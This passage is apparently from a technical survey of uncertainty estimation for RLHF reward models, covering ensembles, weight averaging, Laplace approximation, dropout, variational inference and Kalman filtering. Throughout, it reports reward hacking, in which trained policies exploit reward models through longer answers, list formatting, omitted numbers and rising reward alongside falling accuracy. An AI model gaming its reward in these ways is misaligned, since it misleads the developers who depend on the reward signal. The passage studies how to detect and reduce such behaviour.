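Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the backbone and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. At the rank of 16 that *RewardUQ* uses, an adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 65,536 parameters, or 1.6% of the matrix's 4.2 million. Eight adapters therefore take up little memory. But each one changes the features the backbone computes, so scoring a response with all eight still takes eight passes.

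Small heads also avoid the memory and training time that several full models need, because they all use the same features. Banerjee and colleagues worked with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that takes up 9.34 GB. Ten copies would need about 90 GB, whereas ten linear heads have only 20,480 parameters in total. Training one full model took 51 hours on four GPUs, so training ten would have taken about 510 hours. Training the heads added 7 hours to the original 51.

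The drawback is that linear heads may differ very little once fully trained. Their loss on frozen features is convex, with no separate valleys, so heads fully trained on the same comparisons would generally reach the same weights. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. By a rough calculation, their 2,060 steps could move a weight by at most about 0.02, which is also a typical size for a starting weight in a layer that wide. Much of the disagreement they measured may therefore come from the random starting weights rather than from gaps in the comparisons. Heads with hidden layers, like the 20 that *RewardUQ* trains, don't have a convex loss and can reach different weights.

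Another option is to train the shared backbone together with the heads. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, did this with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. When scored with a larger gold reward model, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained with three full copies of the reward model. The shared-backbone version needed one pass through the comparisons, while the full copies needed three and did not prevent overoptimisation after only one. The experiment used one instruction dataset and a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters.

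Other evidence favours adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, whether heads or adapters did better depended on the backbone. Heads gained a lot from a backbone already tuned as a reward model, but did worse than adapters on a generic language model.

### A random part that training never changes

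Heads that otherwise converge to the same answer would keep disagreeing if each contained a random component that training could not change. The most elaborate ensembles of heads, which their developers call epistemic neural networks, use this idea.

An ordinary network computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$. An epistemic neural network also takes an index $z$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and computes $f_\theta(x,z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible function, and the variation in output across values of $z$ represents uncertainty that more data might resolve. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ selects one of the $K$ members.

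Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a reward model of this kind at Google DeepMind, on a Gemma backbone with 9 billion parameters. For an index $z$ between 1 and 100, the score is

$$r(x,y,z) = r_0(x,y) + p_z(x,y) + d_z(x,y)$$

Here $r_0$ is an ordinary point estimate. The prior network $p_z$ is small and has fixed random weights, and the differential network $d_z$ is somewhat larger and is trained.

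For each batch of comparisons, the researchers first update the backbone and the point estimate with the usual loss. They then freeze the backbone and train each differential network separately, so that the whole sum predicts the choices. This trains $d_z$ to cancel the errors of $p_z$ where there are comparisons, but the random values of $p_z$ remain elsewhere because nothing trains $d_z$ to cancel them. In the toy example, the prior networks would supply a random $w_1 - w_2$ that neither long training nor a weight penalty on $d_z$ could remove.

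The researchers report that the extra networks increase the parameter count by less than 5%. They measure disagreement as the variance of the predicted preference probability across the 100 indices. This variance depends only on differences between scores, so the scores don't need to be centred. They use the variance to choose which comparisons to label, and report that this greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

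An epinet replaces the separate members with one small network that takes $z$ as an input, again with a trained part and a fixed random part. In the 2023 paper's tests, an epinet matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. Those tests used synthetic problems generated by a network with 50 units in each hidden layer, so the result may not carry over to language.

The same tests also show why it is hard to recognise a good ensemble from its accuracy. Most of the methods predicted single labels about equally well and differed only on joint predictions of several labels. With the three equally likely settings of the toy model, one rater prefers the short correct answer with probability 0.50, just as if raters were evenly split. But two raters would agree with probability 0.69, compared with 0.50 under an even split, because under two of the three settings most raters make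 the same choice.

### Averaging the weights

A developer who mainly wants a better score can merge the members into one network by averaging their parameters, as Google did for Gemma 3. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *WARM*. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single member. If the members are linear heads on a frozen backbone, the merged model's score is exactly the mean of their scores.

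Whole networks have no such guarantee, so the method relies on an observed regularity called linear mode connectivity. Roughly, a network made by interpolating between two members' weights performs at least as well as the same interpolation between their performances. Fine-tuned models tend to have this property if they share pretraining. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages the weights of models fine-tuned on different rewards, also depends on shared pretraining.

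On a summarisation task, Ramé and colleagues found that a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. Averaging an ensemble into one set of parameters therefore keeps some of its benefit, but there are no longer several models whose disagreement can be measured.

The method also rules out separately pretrained members, because such networks arrange their internal features differently and averaging their weights would scramble those features. *Rewarded soups* mentions attempts to line up different networks by reordering their neurons, with moderate results so far. This restriction would matter little if members fine-tuned from the same backbone were diverse enough.

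### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the main test of that question. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts in the article. The news task involved no preference data because its reward came from a classifier that checks whether one text supports another.

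The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant answers (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models' scores diverged when the researchers used the models to select responses. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and the other models then scored its choice. The selecting model's own score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the winner. Models from the same pretraining run gave the winners 2.63 on average, a gain 89% as large, and models from other runs gave them 2.35, a gain 76% as large. These percentages are almost the same for the best of two as for the best of 64, so the selecting model's overstatement grows roughly in proportion to the apparent gain.

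Two of these models from different pretraining runs chose the same winner out of 64 candidates 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run with different fine-tuning seeds. For the smallest models, the rates were 30% and 59%. Fine-tuning seeds therefore produced more disagreement in the larger models, though still less than pretraining seeds did.

As reinforcement learning trained the policy, the reward models' rankings of its summaries became less correlated. The correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between models from the same run.

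The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The table gives the win rate of best-of-n responses against the starting policy, with n = 64 for Reddit and n = 32 for the assistant, using the mean score. A larger T5 reward model served as the judge.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
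| Reddit, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretraining ensembles do best in every row, but the same number of parameters could instead go into one larger model. Five models of 770 million parameters have 3.85 billion in total, yet on Reddit they only equal a single model of 3 billion. Five of the smallest models do clearly worse there than a single model of 770 million. Ensembles compare better on the assistant task, where the five 770-million models beat the single 3-billion model by 1.3 points. An ensemble probably makes most sense for a developer who already uses the largest backbone available.

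Most of the gain from using several reward models seems to come from averaging out their individual errors. The plain mean of their scores, which ignores disagreement, usually did about as well as the rules that lower a score when the models disagree.

The difference was bigger with reinforcement learning. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the researchers halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The judge's average score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble. This fall is overoptimisation, which the pretraining ensemble greatly reduced but did not prevent. With larger reward models, the judge's scores did not fall in this way for the pretraining ensembles.

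That judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. The researchers therefore added a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 language model, for the largest reward models. It also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the first judge's had. They showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for best-of-n on the assistant task. On the news task, either kind of ensemble helped only slightly.

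### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five forms of reward hacking in the trained policies' writing that even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent. The assistant came to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in both length and overlap with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on individual ensemble members mostly drifted in the same directions.

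The summaries grew longer because raters had slightly preferred longer ones, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths that no rater had seen. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

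$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\rho\right)$$

This makes $K$ members equivalent to $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under the limit of 2. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, a single reward model overrated the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses by 2.51. Averaging five members with that correlation lowers this error to 1.94, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to 1.78.

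As the members' errors become more correlated, the error of their mean grows but their disagreement shrinks. Their expected average squared distance from the mean is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(K-1)/K$. Members can therefore agree because they are all accurate or because they share the same errors, which may partly explain why Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and real error.

Recent work suggests that the choice of base model matters a great deal for making the members' errors less correlated. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion (roughly, warmth and connection to others). The difference appeared even with identical preference data and fine-tuning, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models' word probabilities.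 *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on. Members built on the same base model would probably share such biases, and changing the fine-tuning seed would not reveal them.

Mixing model families is therefore an obvious step beyond mixing pretraining seeds, but it does not guarantee safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school math problems, using the average verdict of four language models from different families as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but with longer training it kept rising while the true accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and none was a reward model trained on preferences, so an ensemble of real reward models might be harder to exploit. Weight averaging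 doesn't remove errors that the models share either. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a weight-averaged reward model scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and the policy became more biased as it trained.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates long answers by one point, their scores are the same as those accurate members would give if long answers really were one point better. As with a missing feature, finding the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

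A single stronger language model is a doubtful substitute. Random noise in its judgements looks exactly like an error that all the members share, so the developer would overestimate the shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside judges removes this overestimate if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. They think such independence is more plausible for an exact checker and a language model than for two closely related language models.

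## Approximating a posterior over the weights of one network

An ensemble represents the posterior with a few separately trained parameter settings. Another approach is to train one network and then work out how far its parameters could move while still fitting the comparisons. This needs only one full training run and gives a distribution from which any number of plausible reward functions can be sampled.

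### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to a constant. Finding the constant means integrating the likelihood times the prior over all parameter settings. Because of the sigmoid in Bradley-Terry, this integral has no closed form, even for a linear head with a Gaussian prior. Numerical integration works for the toy reward model with weights on correctness and length, where a grid of 100 values per weight has 10,000 points, but the same grid for a linear head with 2,048 weights has $10^{4096}$ points, too many to evaluate.

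*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a model that scores the steps of a solution. The paper calls the integral "generally intractable" and substitutes a weighted sum over ensemble members. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the grid by moving through parameter space and visiting settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step must evaluate the likelihood of all the comparisons, and a chain often needs a thousand steps or more, so developers who use it on neural networks usually run it on the final layer only.

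Even if we assume the posterior is Gaussian, its covariance matrix for a network with 2 billion parameters has $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries, which would take up 16 billion gigabytes. Practical methods therefore restrict which parameters can vary, or how they can vary together.

### A Gaussian at the peak

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained reward model at its MAP estimate, the peak of the posterior. Near the peak, the log posterior is roughly an upside-down parabola, which is the shape of a Gaussian's logarithm. The method therefore approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak, whose inverse covariance is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior there. In directions where the curvature is sharp, the data determine the parameters closely and the Gaussian is narrow.

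Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, list the difficulties of doing this for a whole language model. Computing the Hessian takes a full pass over a dataset that keeps growing, the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of parameters, and the matrix may not be a valid inverse covariance. They compute the exact Hessian for only the final layer of their reward model and use it to choose which comparisons to label. That layer has about 512 parameters, so its Hessian has only about 262,000 entries.

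The last-layer case is simple enough to derive in full. With the backbone frozen, a response is a feature vector $z$ and its score is $\theta^\top z$. For training pair $i$, let $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and let $m_i = \theta^\top d_i$ be the margin between their scores. Apart from a constant, the negative log posterior is

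$$L(\theta) = \sum_i -\log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Differentiating once gives

$$\nabla L = -\sum_i \big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\, d_i + \lambda\theta$$

and differentiating again gives the Hessian:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i c_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad c_i = \sigma'(m_i) = \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)$$

The number $c_i$ weights each pair by how uncertain its label was. It is 0.25 when the model gives each response an even chance, and close to zero when the model is confident. For a new pair with feature difference $d$, the margin then has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}^\top d$ and variance

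$$d^\top H^{-1} d$$

Suppose the toy reward model has 50 of its usual training pairs, each with $d_i = (1, 1)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The MAP estimate is 1.68 for each weight, which gives a margin of 3.36 and a preference probability of 0.97 on the training pairs. The weight $c_i$ is then 0.032, and the 50 pairs together add 1.62 to every entry of the Hessian:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2.62 & 1.62 \\ 1.62 & 2.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

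This matrix multiplies the vector $(1, 1)$ by 4.25 and the vector $(1, -1)$ by 1. The variance is therefore $2/4.25 = 0.47$ for a pair like the training pairs, and $2/1 = 2$ for a short correct answer against a long wrong one.

| New pair | $d$ | Margin at the peak | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with every $c_i$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training pairs | (1, 1) | 3.36 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
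| First answer three units more correct, one unit shorter | (3, −1) | 3.36 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| Short correct answer, long wrong one | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The point estimate gives 0.97 for each of the first two pairs. Averaging over the Gaussian gives 0.96 for the familiar pair and 0.84 for the unfamiliar one.

The approximation is good in this example. It gives a standard deviation of 0.69 for the familiar pair and an average margin of 3.36, while numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.71 and 3.52.

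More pairs of the same kind reduce the standard deviation slowly, because the model already predicts their labels. The standard deviation is still 0.49 with 5,000 pairs.

### Treating every comparison alike

The last column of the table shows the effect of a common shortcut, leaving out the weights $c_i$. These weights depend on the current parameters, so a developer who keeps collecting labels has to recompute the whole sum each time the parameters change. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping them, so each new comparison only adds $d_i d_i^\top$ to the matrix.

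This overstates how much the model has learned from labels it could already predict. In the example, the standard deviation for the familiar pair falls from 0.69 to 0.14, and with 5,000 pairs it would be 0.014 instead of 0.49.

The shortcut can change which pair looks most uncertain, which might matter more to a developer than a change in scale. Suppose 50 pairs differ only in feature A and raters all agree on them, while 20 pairs differ only in feature B and raters split evenly. With the weights, the standard deviation is 0.52 for A and 0.41 for B. Without them, it is 0.14 for A and 0.22 for B, so the order is reversed.

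The uncertainty of each score can also mislead when two responses are compared. *RewardUQ* uses $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ as the uncertainty of each response's score and bounds a preference by comparing the top of one response's range with the bottom of the other's. In the toy model, responses with features (3, 3) and (2, 2) have standard deviations of 2.06 and 1.37, which add up to 3.43. But the same weights produce both scores, so most of the error cancels and the true standard deviation of the margin is 0.69. The bounds are safe but, in this case, five times too wide.

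### What a Laplace approximation leaves out

A last-layer posterior treats the backbone's features as certain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses part of what this misses. It analyzes how much a response's score, relative to the average for the same prompt, changes when the parameters move slightly. The paper proves that the squared sensitivity to all parameters equals the squared sensitivity to the head plus a further term for the backbone. Looking only at the head can therefore make a score seem more robust than it is. Ranking responses by their sensitivity to the head may still be useful, since in the paper's experiments, responses that were robust to changes in the head also tended to be robust to changes in the whole network.

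For a linear head, the average score under a Laplace posterior equals the point estimate's score, so only the spread of scores can change how the policy is trained.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extend the approximation into the backbone by applying it to the LoRA adapters. The score is no longer linear in the parameters, so they replace the network with its tangent at the peak:

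$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y) + g^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. The variance of the score is then $g^\top H^{-1} g$, the last-layer formula with the gradient in place of the features. Yang and colleagues say that this usually predicts better than sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the network with them. They used the result to penalise uncertain scores in best-of-n sampling.

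An adapter is small compared with the network, but its Hessian can still be large. The Hessian for one adapter with 65,536 parameters has 4.3 billion entries and takes up 17 GB, so implementations also need a structured approximation to the matrix.

The tangent can also miss uncertainty entirely. Suppose the earlier score is $r = 2 - 4\max(0, w)$, where $w$ controls the response to an unfamiliar feature, and the posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian centred on −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The score is flat at −0.1, so its gradient is zero and the linearised method gives it a standard deviation of zero. But $w$ has a 46% probability of being positive, and the true standard deviation of the score is 2.2. More generally, a single Gaussian describes the posterior only around one peak. If training could have reached quite different weights that fit equally well, only a separate training run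 would find them.

### Leaving dropout switched on

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training. The developer scores the same response several times, with a different random selection set to zero each time, and uses the mean as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. This doesn't require computing a Hessian or storing a second model.

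One version in *RewardUQ* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons and infers a reward from how much more likely each response has become. The masks apply to the features just before the last layer, so one pass through the backbone is enough for all of them.

The trouble is that the size of the noise depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses, and not on how many comparisons support each weight. For a linear head with dropout rate $p$ on its features, the variance of a margin is

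$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \theta_j^2 d_j^2$$

The squares remove the signs, so the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ get the same variance. With weights of 1.68 and a dropout rate of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 1.6 for both, although the training data contain 50 pairs of one kind and none of the other. Collecting more pairs of the kind already in the data would increase the standard deviation, because the weights would grow.

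Dropout inside a deep network has more complicated effects and may do better than this. But Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite earlier studies that found that dropout approximates the posterior poorly, and dropout was the weakest method in their own tests.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference chooses a family of distributions that is easy to sample from and searches for the member closest to the posterior. A common choice gives every weight its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) states the standard objective. For an approximating distribution $q$, training minimises

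$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term favors parameter settings that predict the comparisons, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Their sum differs from the KL divergence between $q$ and the true posterior only by a constant, so the search doesn't need the integral that makes the exact posterior intractable. Each training step draws noise $\epsilon$, sets each weight to $\mu + s\epsilon$, and adjusts $\mu$ and $s$ by ordinary gradient descent.

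The chosen family of distributions limits what the method can represent. In the toy example, the comparisons determine the sum of the two weights much better than their difference, so the weights are negatively correlated in the posterior. A distribution that treats them as independent can't represent this correlation. The closest such distribution to the Gaussian derived above gives each weight a variance of $1/2.62 = 0.38$. The standard deviation of the margin is then 0.87 for both kinds of pair, instead of 0.69 for one and 1.41 for the other. As with dropout, the developer can no longer tell which pair the data never covered.

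### A reward model built from sparse factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference in a more elaborate design. Its reward model describes each response by 1,024 non-negative factors and multiplies them by a shared set of non-negative weights. The priors favour values near zero, so that a few factors explain each score. This is meant to shrink the weights on spurious factors, such as length, to almost nothing.

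The factors and the shared weights each follow a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers and is easy to sample. The backbone remains a point estimate. These additions raise the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model only slightly, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours.

The table compares accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The ensemble consists of ordinary Bradley-Terry models.

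| Test set | Single Bradley-Terry model | Ensemble | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The advantage was largest when data was scarce. The model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary one trained on 20,000. Its scores also depended less on answer length. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

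The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter language models against their reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 67.5 to 75.0, but two thirds of the gain came from one trivia benchmark on which the starting model did unusually badly. The other model's average went from 62.1 to 62.2, and training it against a rival reward model gave 63.9. The paper reports much lower averages for the starting models, 62.8 and 55.7, which don't match its own benchmark scores. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained Llama model in 51% of judgements and the original in 31%.

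The accuracy gains are hard to attribute to the posterior. Sparse, non-negative weights might reduce the influence of length even without a distribution over them. The training objective also departs from Bayes' rule, because Duan and colleagues multiply the KL terms by $10^{-5}$. With the loss averaged over 40,000 comparisons, the standard multiplier for the shared weights would be $1/40{,}000$, which is close to the value they use. But each response has its own factors, for which the standard multiplier would be about 1. The prior therefore has very little influence on the factors' distributions, which are probably closer to learned noise than to a posterior.

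### Updating after every label

The methods so far fit the posterior to a fixed set of comparisons. If labels arrive one at a time, a developer has to repeat some or all of the fitting after each one. Zhou and Biyik avoid this with an extended Kalman filter, a method from navigation and robotics that updates an estimate of a hidden quantity after each noisy measurement. Here, the hidden quantity is the reward model's parameters, and each label is a measurement.

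A filter over all the parameters would again need an enormous covariance matrix. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the parameters move only in 200 directions:

$$\theta = \theta_* + A u$$

where $\theta_*$ is a starting point from brief ordinary training, the columns of $A$ are the fixed directions, and $u$ is a vector of 200 coordinates with a Gaussian distribution. To find the directions, they train on eight comparisons for 420 steps, save 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way, and extract the main directions in which the snapshots vary.

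The filter predicts the probability $\hat p$ of each label before it arrives. Let $J$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to $u$, and let $Y$ be the label, one or zero. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ then change as follows:

$$K = \frac{\Sigma J}{J^\top \Sigma J + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(Y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K J^\top \Sigma$$

A surprising label moves the mean a long way, especially in directions where the covariance is still large. After the update, the filter can discard the comparison. Adding a little noise before each update keeps the covariance from shrinking to zero.

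The number $V$ is the assumed variance of a label, which Zhou and Biyik fix at 0.07. The true variance is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 for an evenly balanced pair. In the toy model with a prior variance of one on each weight, the first label should reduce the variance of the margin from 2 to about 1.33. With $V = 0.07$ it falls to 0.72, so the filter gives that label too much weight. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

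The choice of directions can cause a worse problem. Training in the toy example never changes $w_1 - w_2$, so a subspace built from the training path would leave that difference fixed, and the posterior would show no uncertainty about the short correct answer. Random directions avoid this problem. In a test on one task, they matched or outperformed the directions from training once the subspace was large enough.

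### How well the filter worked

Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and mazes. The reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. A program supplied the labels by comparing short stretches of recorded behaviour, and roughly 5 to 15% of the labels were wrong. Each method started with eight labels and then received 60 more, either for random pairs or, in the active variant, for pairs chosen to reveal as much as possible about the parameters.

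The other methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer. The researchers scored each run by how well the reward model predicted held-out labels throughout the 60 queries, so a method that learned early scored higher.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries instead of picking at random | Lead of the active filter over the active method |
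|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer Monte Carlo | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

The filter clearly beat everything except last-layer Monte Carlo, and it was much faster. A run with active queries took 12 minutes with the filter, 355 with Laplace and 780 with Monte Carlo. The ensemble took about five times as long as the filter. The filter was faster partly because it learned only from the newest label, whereas the other methods retrained on all the labels each time. When the researchers cut the other methods' computation to match the filter's, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences, and the filter was still the fastest.

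But the filter's active variant did not significantly beat its random one. In the table, the filter with random queries was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries, so its advantage came mainly from fitting well with few labels and hardly at all from using its uncertainty to pick them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the filter may overfit the eight initial comparisons less than the other methods.

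Choosing queries by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted label also gave the filter no advantage over random queries. With labels from real crowd workers, all the methods predicted poorly, and choosing queries didn't help any of them. Zhou and Biyik think the workers' preferences differed too much for a single Gaussian to describe.

Policies trained with the better reward models performed about as well as those trained with the others, and all performed close to or slightly below a policy trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models. Their closest test used images, and they froze a pretrained backbone and applied the filter only to the head. The filter did about as well as the ensemble in this test.

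### Uncertain parameters and noisy rewards

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response, as a Laplace approximation can, but their variance usually has a different meaning. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a head of this kind on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. The variance is large where ratings of similar responses differ, so it describes randomness in the labels. All the parameters are still point estimates. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three such models and measure how much their scores disagree.

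The toy example shows how different the two quantities are. Suppose the raters split 25 to 25 on the 50 training pairs. The MAP weights are then zero and the predicted probability is 0.50, the same as for the short correct answer. But the Laplace standard deviation of the margin is only 0.28, compared with 0.69 when the raters agreed, because evenly divided votes are strong evidence that the margin is close to zero. A network that outputs its own variance could correctly output a large one for these pairs, because the raters disagree. For the short correct answer, which no training pair resembles, the network's variance is an extrapolation, just like its score.

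*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over the reward from a few example preferences in the prompt, rather than taking it from a trained head. More examples can narrow this distribution, but it describes the preferences in the prompt, not the network's weights.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2025) learns a mean and variance for each response's score from pairwise choices alone. The probability of a choice is the sigmoid of the score gap, averaged over both score distributions. Training tends to reduce the variance on pairs the model ranks correctly and increase it on pairs it gets wrong. But little can be inferred about the variance from a single choice, because a gap of 2 with no variance and a mean gap of about 3.1 with a standard deviation of 2 both predict the preferred answer with probability 0.88.

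Sun and colleagues' model responded to label noise as intended. As they reversed more of the training labels, its uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference. An ensemble did not show this pattern, which is unsurprising if its disagreement measures something other than label noise.

Sun and colleagues also claim that their model detects unfamiliar inputs. They measure uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, and they found more overlap on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. But overlap depends on the means as well as the variances. On their measure, two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap by 0.14 if their means are four units apart and by 0.88 if they are one unit apart. The model may just have given the unfamiliar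 responses similar scores, which it could do without estimating what it had not learned.

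## Testing whether the estimated uncertainty predicts real error

Ensembles and approximate posteriors both estimate how uncertain a score is. The estimate is useful only if it tends to be large where the reward model is wrong. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't test this, because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Ordinary calibration can't test it either, because it compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and a predicted probability mixes disagreement among raters with a lack of evidence.

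### Two labels on the same pair

Suppose two reward models predict how raters will choose between responses A and B. One model has concluded that raters are evenly split, so each vote is the toss of a fair coin. The other has concluded that 90% of raters prefer the same response, but gives equal odds to that response being A or B. Both predict A with probability 0.50 for a single vote. For two votes they differ:

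| Model | One vote for A | Two votes for A | Two votes for B | One vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rate of 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The 0.41 is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.1^2$. Under the second model, a first vote for A makes another more likely because it is evidence that most raters prefer A, whereas under the fair-coin model the votes are independent.

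Joint log-loss turns this difference into a score. For an ensemble of $K$ members and a batch of labels $Y_1, \dots, Y_\tau$, it is

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{\tau} p_k(Y_j)\right)$$

The measure multiplies each member's probabilities for the labels, then averages the products over members. With one label, the loss is the ordinary log-loss of the average prediction, and both models in the example lose 0.69 whichever label is observed. With two labels and a true rate of 0.9, the fair-coin model loses 1.39 on average and the other loses 1.16. If raters are evenly split, the losses are 1.39 and 1.65, so the measure doesn't simply favour the model that expresses more doubt. The gap grows with the number of labels. With ten labels and a true rate of 0.9, the losses are 6.9 and 3.9.

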